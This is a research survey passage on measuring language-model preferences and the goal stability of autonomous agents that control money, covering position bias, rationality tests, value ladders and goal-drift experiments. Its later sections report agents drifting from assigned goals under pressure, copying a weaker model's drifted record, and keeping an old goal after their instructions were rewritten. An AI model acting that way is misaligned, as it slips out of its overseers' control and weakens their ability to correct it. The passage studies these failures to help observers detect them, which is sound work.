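Models often favour an option because of its label or position. Buchanan and Foster presented pairs of portfolios in both orders to seven open models and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio was clearly better. It happened in 14% of cases that required a trade-off between return and risk, and in 42% of cases where the two portfolios had about the same fitted utility.

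Mazeika and colleagues interpret giving the same letter in both orders as a way of expressing indifference. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car, but it consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000. Averaging over both orders counts "always A" as choosing each option 50% of the time, and this made the fitted utility functions better at predicting held-out choices.

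Averaging can also hide a preference. Suppose the example agent prefers H to C by 1.6 in log-odds, but also has a bias of 4 towards whichever option is labelled A. It will pick H 99.6% of the time when H is A and 8% of the time when H is B. The average is 54%, which looks like near-indifference. Buchanan and Foster instead take half the difference between the log-odds of A in the two orders. This removes the bias and recovers the gap of 1.6, which means the agent would pick H 83% of the time without the bias. Real payments don't come labelled A and B, so the observer can check whether 54% or 83% predicts them better.

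The wording of the question can matter even more. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages, different phrasings and added typos. But when Buchanan and Foster rewrote their question as a compact table, the estimate of β for Ministral 3 fell from 0.011 to 0.004. The lower estimate reverses the prediction above, so we would now expect the model to take the riskier portfolio. The two results are compatible, because a correlation over hundreds of very different outcomes can stay high while close trade-offs change. Anyone who cares about one close trade-off should test several wordings of that question.

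How the observer handles refusals can change the result. Suppose the agent is asked 100 times to choose between H and C, and it picks H 60 times, C 5 times and refuses 35 times. If the observer discards the refusals, the rate for H is 92%. Zhou and Ackerman count each unusable answer as half a vote for each option, which would lower the rate to 78% and roughly halve the Thurstonian gap. Chawla and colleagues add a term to their model for the chance that an answer is random. Whatever the method, the observer should report the number of refusals beside the fitted utilities.

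A forced choice can also hide incomplete preferences, because an agent may pick each option half the time whether it is indifferent or can't compare the outcomes. The observer can test for this by improving one option slightly. An agent that was indifferent between a car and $3,000 should take $3,100 over the car, while one that can't compare them may still have no preference. The steps in the GPT-4o example, from $1,000 to $3,000 to $10,000, are too large to distinguish these cases. The observer can also add "no preference" as a third answer, though some agents may then use it to avoid hard questions.

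### Asking a model and watching an agent

A model loses nothing by answering a question about a hospital, whereas an agent that makes a donation has less money left for computing. Economists have long distinguished stated preferences from revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) explain in *Alignment Revisited* that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals and what is socially desirable, while revealed preferences also reflect real constraints.

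Zhou and Ackerman tested whether elicited preferences affect how well a model works. They told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Other models then judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. Work for an outcome the model had ranked highly beat work for one it had ranked low 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. A direct instruction to try hard raised the win rate to 76.8%, so the models were able to do better.

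This is good evidence against using fitted utilities to predict effort, but weaker evidence against using them to predict choices. A model might write equally well for any cause and still always pick the hospital when it controls the money. For a freebooter, the best evidence would be a record of how it chose to spend money it controlled.

### Using the agent's own log

A list of payments doesn't fully describe an agent's choices, because it leaves out the options the agent turned down. For each decision, the observer should try to reconstruct the following:

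| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every option the agent knew about, including waiting | A payment is evidence only about options it could have chosen instead. |
| Prices and the agent's balance | It may buy computing because it is about to run out. |
| What it had read, and the odds it assigned | A strange choice may come from a mistaken belief. |
| Messages telling it what to do | The choice may reflect somebody else's preference. |
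| The model and the current SOUL.md | Choices made before a change may not predict those made after it. |

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of patients and let them diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. Separately, they asked each model how likely the illness was. They then used each model's estimates to calculate which penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral best explained its decisions. Only the ratios between the penalties are meaningful, because scaling them all up would change the predicted choices in the same way as assuming the model decides less randomly.

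The same method would work on the example agent. Suppose it sometimes finds a new payment page that may belong to the hospital or a scammer. If it pays when it thinks the page is at least 90% likely to be genuine and otherwise waits, it treats paying a scammer as nine times as bad as missing a donation. But if it says 90% when it acts as though the chance were 75%, the true ratio is only three. The observer can't avoid this problem by asking the agent about its priorities, because all the models that Yamin and colleagues tested struggled to describe the costs that best explained their own decisions.

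Logs are also short, and Ellis and Huang (2026) note in *Should I State or Should I Show?* that a limited number of choices typically can't determine a preference. If the agent chose H over R in ten of twelve monthly payments, the 95% confidence interval for its choice rate runs from 52% to 98%, so the Thurstonian gap could be anywhere from almost zero to about 2. Even this wide interval assumes twelve independent decisions, and an agent that reads about last month's payment and repeats it may have decided only once.

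The observer can add to the log by making real offers, such as a discount on computing or a promise to match a donation. Making the offers at random times keeps them from tending to coincide with, say, a low balance. The observer wants to know what the agent will do next, so fitting the scale to the earlier part of the log and testing it on the later part is better than testing it on payments held back at random.

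## Testing the fitted preferences

Predicting held-out answers is an easy test for a utility function, because the function was fitted to answers to the same kind of question. Predicting the example agent's next payment is harder, because the function must work for gambles and for options the agent has never seen, and the agent's spending must match the preferences it states in its answers.

### The four axioms

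Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave several families of language models a set of choices that test Completeness, Transitivity, Continuity and Independence. They scored each model by the share of its choices that satisfied the axioms. Some of the problems stated a clear goal, while others left the model to decide what mattered. Models that reasoned before answering consistently scored higher than models that answered at once. Tak and colleagues considered the models that answered at once too inconsistent to use in economic settings and fitted utility functions only to reasoning models.

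Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was examined most closely. It had to choose between a certain sum of money and a chance of a larger one, for example $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. With reasoning on, the model switched from the certain sum to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average value became higher. Its utility for money was close to a straight line, and it weighted outcomes nearly in line with their stated probabilities.

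This looks like expected-utility maximisation, but a model can also make the same choices by treating the question as arithmetic. It multiplies $100 by 0.1 and compares the result with $5, and any agent that always picks the larger expected payoff satisfies all four axioms. The example agent can't do this when it chooses between a research project and a gamble on a hospital donation, because nobody has given it a number for either. Buchanan and Foster's twelve models were all risk averse when they chose between portfolios, where no single multiplication gives the answer.

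The same Qwen model behaved differently when it didn't know the odds. Tak and colleagues offered it a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and a similar bet on an unknown mix, and it strongly favoured the known odds. One such choice might only reflect a pessimistic guess about the mix. But an agent that prefers the known odds whether red or black wins would have to believe that each colour has less than a 50% chance, which is impossible if one of them must come up. No combination of probabilities and utilities fits those choices. An observer should therefore be careful when predicting whether the example agent will choose a hospital that publishes its success rate or one that doesn't.

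Prompts about emotion also changed the model's choices. After a prompt that described even mild fear, the model never gambled, however good the odds. After one about anger, it gambled more often, even when the certain sum was larger than the gamble's average value. Its score on the axioms fell only modestly. A freebooter's choices could change similarly if it read an alarming note in its own memory, such as a record of losing money to a scammer the day before. Its choices might then be as consistent as ever but no longer match a utility function that the observer fitted a week earlier.

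### Moral choices and pooled answers

Tests on moral questions, which involve no numbers to multiply, give less impressive results. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short scenarios, each describing a violation of a different moral principle, such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which violation was worse. They used six sets of scenarios of varying severity and presented each pair in both orders, making 12 tests per model and 60 in total.

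A model's answers vary, so Wasson and colleagues needed a definition of transitivity that allows for chance. They used three.

| Standard | What it requires | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility model | One ranking, which the model follows at least half the time on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| High certainty model | One ranking, which the model follows at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 |
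| General random utility model | Several rankings, from which the model draws one each time it answers | 13 of 60 |

Passing 36 of 60 tests is far better than chance, since random answers would almost never pass. The seven principles form 21 pairs. If a coin toss decided which principle won each pair, the results would fit a single ranking about once in 400 tries. Most of the models therefore had some kind of ranking most of the time, but it was weak. GPT-5.2 was the exception, passing the first standard in ten of its 12 tests and the 90% standard in six.

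The rankings were also unstable. It may be reasonable for a model to rank loyalty differently when the scenarios are more severe, but the order of presentation shouldn't matter. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking or the cycles in it, and in one set Grok's ranking was almost completely reversed.

Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 tests, which gave four of the five models a ranking that passed both the first and third standards. All four rankings put physical harm first and disloyalty last. For three of the four models, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate tests.

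Averaging can produce a ranking where none exists. Suppose an observer asks the example agent about a donation (H), research (R) and computing (C), using two wordings.

| Choice rate | First wording | Second wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| H over R | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| R over C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| H over C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first wording, the agent usually picks H over R, R over C and C over H, which is a cycle. In the second, it has the opposite cycle. The averages still rank H first, then R, then C, and a Thurstonian model would fit them quite well. Averaging over both orders can be a sensible way to deal with a bias towards the option labelled A, but the observer should first look for cycles in each order and wording.

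Wasson and colleagues ran all five models without reasoning and read each preference from the probabilities of the first token. Tak's results suggest that the same models would have done better with reasoning.

### Putting a number on inconsistency

Most large sets of choices violate the axioms somewhere, so measuring the size of the violations is more useful than checking whether there are any. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes ways to do this by comparing a model's answers only with each other, so nobody needs to know the right answers.

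The simplest one is for beliefs. Suppose the example agent finds a new payment page and thinks there is a 70% chance that it is genuine and a 40% chance that it is a scam. It should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the page is genuine, and 40 cents for one that pays $1 if it is a scam. If it buys both, it spends $1.10 and gets back $1 either way. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent is safe from Dutch books if and only if its probabilities obey the laws of probability. Andrews's penalty is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee for each dollar staked. Here it is 5 cents, because the bettor makes 10 cents on two $1 bets.

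Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated this profit for language models' forecasts of events based on stock returns. The forecasts were substantially inconsistent, and more so when the events had richer logical connections. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could make the inconsistency ten times as large. These are faults in a model's beliefs, so an agent could have them even if its preferences were consistent.

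To test the preferences, Andrews uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat about how people spend a budget when prices change. Suppose the example agent has $100 a month to spend on blocks of computing and hours of a researcher's time.

| | Price of computing | Price of research | What the agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | $10 | $20 | 2 blocks and 4 hours |
| February | $20 | $10 | 4 blocks and 2 hours |

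In January, the agent spent $100 on one combination when it could have bought February's combination for $80, so it must have liked January's better. But in February, it spent $100 on that month's combination when it could have bought January's for $80, which implies the opposite preference. No utility function for which more is better fits both choices. Afriat's theorem states that such a function can fit all of an agent's choices if and only if they contain no such contradiction, including contradictions that run through a longer chain of purchases.

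The size of the contradiction depends on how much money the agent would have saved. The observer shrinks the agent's budget in each comparison until the contradiction disappears. In this example, that happens at 80% of the budget, so the agent scores 0.8 on an index where 1 is perfectly consistent, and Andrews's penalty is 0.2. According to Andrews, GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 in a 2023 study with four kinds of budget decision. But each decision involved only two goods, and the study used relatively few budgets, so the model had few chances to contradict itself.

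Andrews's last test covers beliefs and preferences together. Suppose that one day the agent bets more on a payment page being genuine than on it being a scam, and the next day it does the opposite. If it is maximising expected utility with fixed beliefs and an aversion to risk, bets on "genuine" can't have been more expensive, relative to bets on "scam", on the first day than on the second. The full test checks every such combination of bets. Andrews found no study that had run it on a language model.

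The main attraction of this approach is that the theorems work in both directions. An agent passes if and only if at least one utility function explains all its choices, so if it passes, no other test of the same choices could rule out such a function. But usually many functions explain the choices, and the agent's aims could still be terrible. Andrews also suggests using the penalties in training, alongside other signals about what a model should value.

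An observer could apply Afriat's test to the example agent's log without asking it anything, but the agent might have almost no chance of failing. If prices barely change and its budget grows every month, the agent can always buy anything it could have bought before, so its purchases can't contradict each other. To make failure possible, the observer would have to offer discounts that make computing relatively cheap in some months and research in others. Andrews recommends keeping the model's role the same throughout a test, which for a freebooter means using the same SOUL.md. The observer should also vary the wording and count any contradictions that result.

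Inconsistency can cost an agent money. Andrews reports that Chadwick and colleagues found in 2025 that models' inconsistent probabilities exposed them to Dutch books, and that cycles in their preferences exposed them to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards. *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, a philosophy paper, argues that any system that works by predicting the next word is guaranteed to have both inconsistent probabilities and intransitive preferences. Even if that is right, the violations could still be small. An agent that scores 0.997 on the budget test has failed it, but a utility function would describe its spending very well.

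### Changing one feature at a time

An agent can be consistent about a fixed list of outcomes and still react strangely when one of them changes slightly. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this with "value ladders". They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and identified the feature that made each one worth choosing. Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote three versions of each outcome with less of that feature and three with more, which together with the original made a ladder of seven steps. A ladder for the example agent might start with a donation that pays to repaint the hospital's corridors and end with one that pays for emergency operations on children.

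A model could fail because a ladder was badly made. To guard against this, people checked the ladders, and another model, GPT-5.5, had to reproduce the intended order. Only 100 of the 146 ladders passed. When the tested models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they agreed with the intended order in about 97% of cases.

Each step was then compared with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder, 20 times per statement, with the two options in either order. This gives seven win rates for each pairing of a ladder with a statement, one per step. If the example agent prefers a donation over research, and a better donation over that one, it shouldn't choose research over the better donation. So the donation's win rate against research should rise or stay level as the donation improves. The main score is the share of pairings in which the win rate never falls from one step to the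 next better one.

This is a strict measure. A curve that otherwise climbs steadily from 10% to 90% fails if one step scores 50% and the next 45%, a difference of one answer in 20. There are six places where the curve can fall. If each had an independent 9% chance of a fall, about 57% of curves would pass.

The table shows this score for six models with reasoning off and on. It also shows how often the choices had a statistically significant trend in a less strict test of whether they follow the ladder overall.

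| Model | Never falls, reasoning off | Never falls, reasoning on | Clear trend, reasoning off | Clear trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

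Reasoning greatly improved the strict score of all three GPT-5.4 models, although it lowered GLM's. The smallest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. Mini beat the larger standard model both with and without reasoning, so consistency didn't increase with size here. Mazeika and colleagues found that consistency grew with capability, but they tested different models on a fixed list of outcomes.

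Reasoning made a clear trend less common in all six models. Flat curves may be part of the explanation. If a model picks the donation every time, whatever it pays for, the curve stays at 100%. It gets full marks on the strict test because it never falls, but it shows no trend. Opus had the best strict score with reasoning, and its curves were notably flat. A flat curve isn't necessarily a mistake, since even the least useful donation might be better than a trivial alternative. But some of the apparent gain from reasoning could come from models becoming more decided about the comparison statement and responding less to the steps.

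Two other measures also suggest that the models respond to the ladders. Ajayi and colleagues fitted the closest curve that never falls to each set of win rates, and it explained 93% of the variation on average. They also used the step number to predict choices they had held back. Given one trial in which the model chose the ladder's statement and another in which it didn't, the prediction was higher for the first about 92% of the time, compared with 66% when they shuffled the step numbers.

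Failures were more common in some subjects than in others. Among models with reasoning on, the share of curves that never fell averaged 89% for outcomes about life and species but only 39% for outcomes about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the training text contains more disagreement about freedom and religion, and that the models reproduce it. An average over all subjects would therefore be a poor guide to the example agent, and the observer should build ladders from the hospitals, research projects and computing the agent actually pays for.

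### How a model can fit well and still fail

Zhou and Ackerman's fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, while nearly every model that Ajayi and colleagues tested failed on at least a fifth of its curves. Both results can be right because an ordinary test set contains many pairs that are easy to predict. Even a model with rather vague preferences will choose saving 1,000 people over saving ten. Neighbouring steps on a ladder, however, are deliberately hard to separate.

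Even an agent that fitted a Thurstonian model perfectly would often fail the strict test. On the scale from the previous section, a donation has a utility 1.0 higher than research, and the agent chooses it over research 84% of the time. If a slightly better donation has a utility another 0.1 higher, the agent should choose it over research 86% of the time. With 20 answers for each donation, the agent would choose the better one less often than the original in about a third of experiments, by chance.

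Ajayi ran the models at temperature 0, where repeated answers are nearly identical, so chance probably explains less of these results. Most win rates were close to 0 or 100%. The models seem to have reacted firmly but inconsistently to the wording of each step. A single scale can't represent such reactions, so they appear as noise.

The fitted function can therefore be reliable for predicting some choices and useless for others. If the example agent's fitted utility is much higher for a donation than for computing, the observer can predict fairly confidently that it will choose the donation. If two hospitals have almost equal utilities, the choice may depend on how their websites describe them. To find where predictions become unreliable, the observer could group the test pairs by the gap between their fitted utilities and check the accuracy in each group.

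### Guesses about what somebody else wants

Some studies with similar titles don't test a model's own preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a traveller or tenant to models and asked what that person would pay. If the person would pay at most $300 for one flight and $250 for another, a $50 difference in price should make the two equally attractive. The researchers also asked the models for this difference directly and checked whether it agreed with the two separate prices.

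The two methods showed a disagreement too large to be chance in 42% to 88% of these comparisons, depending on which of the six models was tested. In 2% to 13% of them, the methods favoured different options. The best possible set of dollar values still left an average error of about 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels.

Those results matter mostly to people who let an assistant shop for them. A freebooter has no such person to satisfy, and it might have consistent preferences of its own but be bad at guessing what a traveller wants. This kind of study therefore shouldn't count as evidence about whether an agent's preferences are consistent.

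### Whether models act on their preferences

All the tests so far rely on what a model says when given a choice. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) compared five leading models' preferences with their behaviour on separate tasks. They asked each model to choose between pairs drawn from 72 entities, and to rank half of the entities directly. The rankings from the pairwise choices agreed closely with the direct rankings, with correlations of about 0.91.

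The models then advised a user which of two entities to give money to. Their advice correlated with their own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When they suggested how to divide $100,000, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. No prompt told them to act on their preferences. However, asking which entity a user should support is very close to asking which one the model prefers, which may partly explain the agreement.

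The refusals are harder to explain that way. All five models more often refused to give advice when the pair included entities they liked less. Three of them nearly always called the choice a personal decision when they refused to discuss a favourite, but gave more varied reasons for the entities they liked least.

The link was much weaker when the models had to do some work. Slama and colleagues told them that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no clear difference. One of the two that did better had an accuracy of 88.9% for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred. On longer tasks that required web searches or hacking puzzles, preferences made no detectable difference, but the experiment was too small to detect a slight effect.

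Zhou and Ackerman found a similar result in their writing competition, where work for preferred outcomes won only 51.2% of comparisons. A direct request for effort had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, but the preferred outcome had no clear effect in any of them.

They also ruled out several simple explanations. A larger gap in utility between outcomes had no more effect than a smaller one, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better writing than no prize. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either.

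The prize did affect the models' work. When the money would go to a harmful cause, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no cause attached. Developers train models not to help with harmful projects, and this training may also have lowered the quality of their writing here. If so, an outcome can affect how hard a model works, but ranking an outcome highly isn't enough to make the model work harder for it.

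Zhou and Ackerman conclude that worrying preferences in a model's ranking aren't necessarily a safety problem. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe. Reassuringly, such an odd ranking didn't affect translation quality. But Slama's results suggest that it could still affect whom a model advises people to help, and a freebooter with money could act on that advice itself.

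Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effect on work. Training to be helpful may push a model to work well whatever cause the work serves, or the preferences may be associations learned from text that don't affect its behaviour. Under the first explanation, the preferences might have more influence in a freebooter, which has no user. Under the second, removing the user should make no difference.

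### Predicting play in games

A preference could also fail to show up in behaviour because the agent plans badly. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to separate a model's preferences from how well it acts on them. Three open models played games of up to five rounds with a scripted partner whose rules they were given. In one game, each player had ten tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common project.

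Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.6 to that player and 0.8 to its partner. A player who cares only about its own money should keep everything, because it loses 0.4 on every token it contributes. If it gives a weight of a to its partner's money and 1 − a to its own, contributing is worthwhile when 0.8a is greater than 0.4(1 − a), that is, when a is above one third. The full utility function also had weights for inequality between the players and for effects on the environment.

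The other part of the model allows for imperfect choice by a player that looks only one round ahead, gives less weight to later rounds, tends to repeat its last move, or sometimes picks at random. Abels and colleagues estimated these habits together with the preferences. Had they estimated the preferences alone, they might have mistaken a player that didn't think ahead for a selfish one. Similarly, if the example agent keeps buying computing, it may only be repeating its last payment.

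They also measured the same preferences with 15 sets of questions about dividing money and supporting environmental causes, ten of them established tests and five of their own. The preferences fitted to those answers did not consistently predict how the models played. But preferences fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others.

This suggests that a record of an agent's decisions in one setting can be a better guide to its behaviour in another than its answers to questions are. However, the games were similar in that the player picked a whole number from 0 to 10 each round, so some of what carried over may have been a habit of picking certain numbers. A harder test would be to fit the example agent's preferences to its payments and then predict which jobs it accepts.

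### Agents that run for weeks

None of these experiments followed an agent that controlled its own money for weeks. In a writing competition, a model can influence the outcome only through the quality of one piece of work, whereas a freebooter can choose which jobs to take, where to send the money and whether to retry failed payments. Those decisions are more like the donation advice, where preferences had a strong effect, than the essays, where they had none.

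Small effects could also add up. Zhou and Ackerman's result is compatible with a true win rate as high as 53.6%, an advantage nobody would notice in a single essay. But if the example agent competed for 101 independent contracts against an otherwise identical agent that didn't care about the outcome, and had a 53.6% chance of winning each one, it would win the majority about three times in four.

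One might also expect the opposite, because a freebooter rereads its files in every session, so a goal written there can affect its work each time. An instruction in SOUL.md to work hard for the hospital would resemble the direct request for effort, which did improve the models' writing. The agent gets no such reminder of a preference that appears only when somebody asks it to choose between A and B. Over several weeks, its behaviour might therefore follow its files much more closely than its fitted utilities.

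An observer could test this on the example agent by finding two hospitals that its files don't mention and that it ranks far apart when asked. For a month, the observer would offer it paid translation jobs, with the proceeds of each job going to one of the two hospitals at random. The observer would measure how many jobs it accepts for each hospital, how long it works on them, how often it tries again after a technical failure and how good the translations are. At the end, the observer could give it a sum to divide between the hospitals. If the agent gave most of the money to its favourite but worked equally hard for both, its fitted utilities would be useful for predicting its donations but not its effort.

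## Checking whether the goal lasts

A utility function fitted to the example agent's payments in January will predict its payments in June only if the agent's preferences stay the same. The agent might also have behaved differently in January if it had started again from the same files, because a language model's output is partly random.

Suppose SOUL.md gives the example agent the goal of helping the hospital, and an observer starts ten copies of the agent with the same files and the same amount of money. In the first month, every copy sends the hospital 80% of its budget. The table shows two ways the sixth month might differ.

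| Sixth month | Average for the hospital | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy sends 50% | 50% | The goal has drifted in the same way everywhere. |
| Five copies send 100% and five send 60% | 80% | The copies have diverged, but the average hasn't moved. |

In the first case, the observer can fit a new utility function to all ten copies. In the second, the old function still describes the average but doesn't describe any individual copy. Someone watching only one freebooter would see its spending change in both cases and couldn't tell which had happened.

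### Scoring drift over time

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it started with. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, score an agent that divides its money between an assigned goal and a competing one:

goal drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money on the goal − money on the competing goal) / total budget

If the example agent has $100 and spends $80 on its goal and $20 on the competing goal, its score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (80 − 20)/100 = 0.2. The score is 0 if all the money goes to its goal and 1 if it all goes to the competing goal. Unspent money counts as if it were split equally between the two goals, so spending $80 on its goal and leaving $20 unspent gives a score of 0.1.

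By this formula, an agent that has always spent 20% of its money elsewhere scores 0.2 every month, although nothing about it has changed. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), whose experiments Menon and colleagues built on, uses a baseline instead. The score is the share of its budget that an agent spends on the goal when nothing is pushing it away, minus the share it spends under test. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.2, and one that stays at 80% scores 0. This suits a freebooter better, because nobody has told it to spend everything on one goal. Its first few months can serve as the baseline.

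Both scores treat every dollar as spent either for the goal or against it. The example agent's computing bill doesn't fit either category, because the agent has to keep running to donate next month. If the price of computing doubles, the agent may give less to the hospital without caring about it any less. The observer can avoid this problem by offering the agent the same test choice every month. The agent was originally indifferent between a research project and a 60% chance of a donation. If it now takes an 80% chance to make the agent indifferent, and its prices and balance haven't changed, research has become more valuable to it relative to a donation and computing.

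### Drift under pressure

Arike and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each run an imaginary investment fund. The prompt told the model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received news stories and emails that pushed it towards the other goal but never directly told it to switch. For example, a model told to minimise emissions might receive a message from a pension trustee whose members were losing money.

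When the prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the model that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should spend its whole budget on it removed most of the drift. Pressure worked better when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty than when it bluntly demanded a change, so the training that made these models good assistants may also have influenced which way they drifted.

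In a harder test, the model first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed this almost perfectly even after 64 simulated quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens of text. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16. The models were generally worse at selling the shares they already held than at buying the right new ones. The example agent might fail in the same way by sending all its new money to the hospital but never cancelling an old monthly payment for research.

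Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the models drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction explains little of the drift. When they replaced the model's own earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of these replies, so the models may have been copying the pattern of their apparent earlier behaviour. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant.

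An agent can also stop before reaching its goal without having taken up a different one. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to produce a set number of valid items. The agents often submitted duplicates or stopped before they had enough. A scaffold that kept a list of the remaining work completed 25–50% of the tasks in settings where standard scaffolds completed none. If the example agent set out to fund 100 operations and stopped at 60, it might just have lost count. An observer who fitted a utility function to its behaviour could then wrongly conclude that it valued the last 40 operations less.

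### Taking over a weaker agent's record

Menon and colleagues repeated the investment test with five newer models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran the last two with and without reasoning. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the five drifted in 30 simulated quarters of pressure, while GPT-4o mini still did.

The newer models did much worse when they had to continue from another model's mistakes. Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from the goal, and let them manage the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3 and the non-reasoning version of Gemini generally drifted even further. With reasoning on, Claude and Gemini usually identified the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently recovered.

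That matters for the earlier example in which a provider withdraws the agent's model and the scaffold switches to another. Even if the new model is more capable and never drifts when tested with empty memory, it may continue a bad habit it finds in its predecessor's records. An observer should therefore test the new model with the agent's actual memory files loaded.

A model's own record can have the same effect. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the original prompt to call for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3 and the non-reasoning version of Claude consistently kept pursuing profit, but Claude usually switched if it could reason first. If the example agent responded as Qwen3 did, it might keep paying for research even after someone changed "research" to "the hospital" in its SOUL.md, because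 its log was full of research payments.

It is hard to predict which models will resist drift, even from whether they give the system prompt, which sets their basic instructions, priority over later messages. Menon and colleagues tested this priority by following a system prompt about profit with a user message asking for low emissions. Qwen3 obeyed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 ones, yet it was among the most prone to drift. Gemini mostly followed the user, but it had switched goals without difficulty when the system prompt itself changed.

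Some apparent drift is also confusion about the instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered from the weaker agent's record only when the prompt made clear that its budget included shares it already held. A vague line in SOUL.md could similarly make the example agent seem to have abandoned a goal it had only interpreted differently.

The results also depended on the task. Menon and colleagues built a second test in which an agent ordered a hospital's emergency queue and had to put insured patients first. The drift score was the share of pairs, each with one insured and one uninsured patient, that the agent put in the wrong order. Two insured and two uninsured patients make four pairs, so one wrongly ordered pair scores 0.25. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, every newer model except Qwen3 recovered almost completely. This may be because sorting a queue is simpler than running a fund.

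In that test, the pressure was to treat the sickest patients first, and critical patients could die at each step, so an agent that drifted was arguably behaving better than one that didn't. A low drift score suggests that an agent is easier to predict, but not necessarily that it is better for the people it affects.

These experiments offered only two goals at a time and showed the model the whole history. A freebooter on a scaffold like OpenClaw begins each session with its files, which may hold only a short summary of what it did. It would have fewer examples to copy but would depend more on what the summary left out.

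### Agents that write their own memory

An agent that rewrites its memory later relies on what it wrote. If it pays for research one month because the hospital's website is down, it may write "paid for research as usual", which gives it a reason to pay for research again the next month. The goal would then change without anyone deciding to change it, and each entry in the log would look reasonable.

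*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested whether restoring the agent's self-description could reverse such a change. The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, started with a file of instructions to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with instructions to be decisive, let the agent build up memories of users who wanted fast, confident answers, and then put the original file back without deleting the memories. Another model judged how decisive the agent was on five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment.

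| Self-description | Memories | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | None | 2.0 |
| Decisive | None | 7.0 |
| Decisive | Kept | 7.0 |
| Careful again | Kept | 5.4 |

The decisive file raised the score by 5.0 points. After Tallam restored the careful file, the score was still 3.4 points above where it had started, so 68% of the increase remained.

The experiment used one small model and five tasks, so the exact figure means little. The memories also recorded that users wanted quick answers, so the agent may have been trying to please them rather than holding on to its old character. It would have been useful to include an agent that collected the same memories under the careful file throughout. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to assume that the example agent will behave as it did last year just because its SOUL.md hasn't changed.

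Memory files can change an agent's preferences without anyone intending it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the strength of a stored preference can shift as an agent repeatedly summarises its notes. The example agent might write that it prefers research to a gamble on a donation unless the chance of success is above 60%. A first summary could shorten this to "prefers research unless a donation is likely", and a second to "prefers research". The last version would rank the options wrongly whenever the chance of success was above 60%. Summaries tend to drop details like this threshold, and a utility function depends on them.

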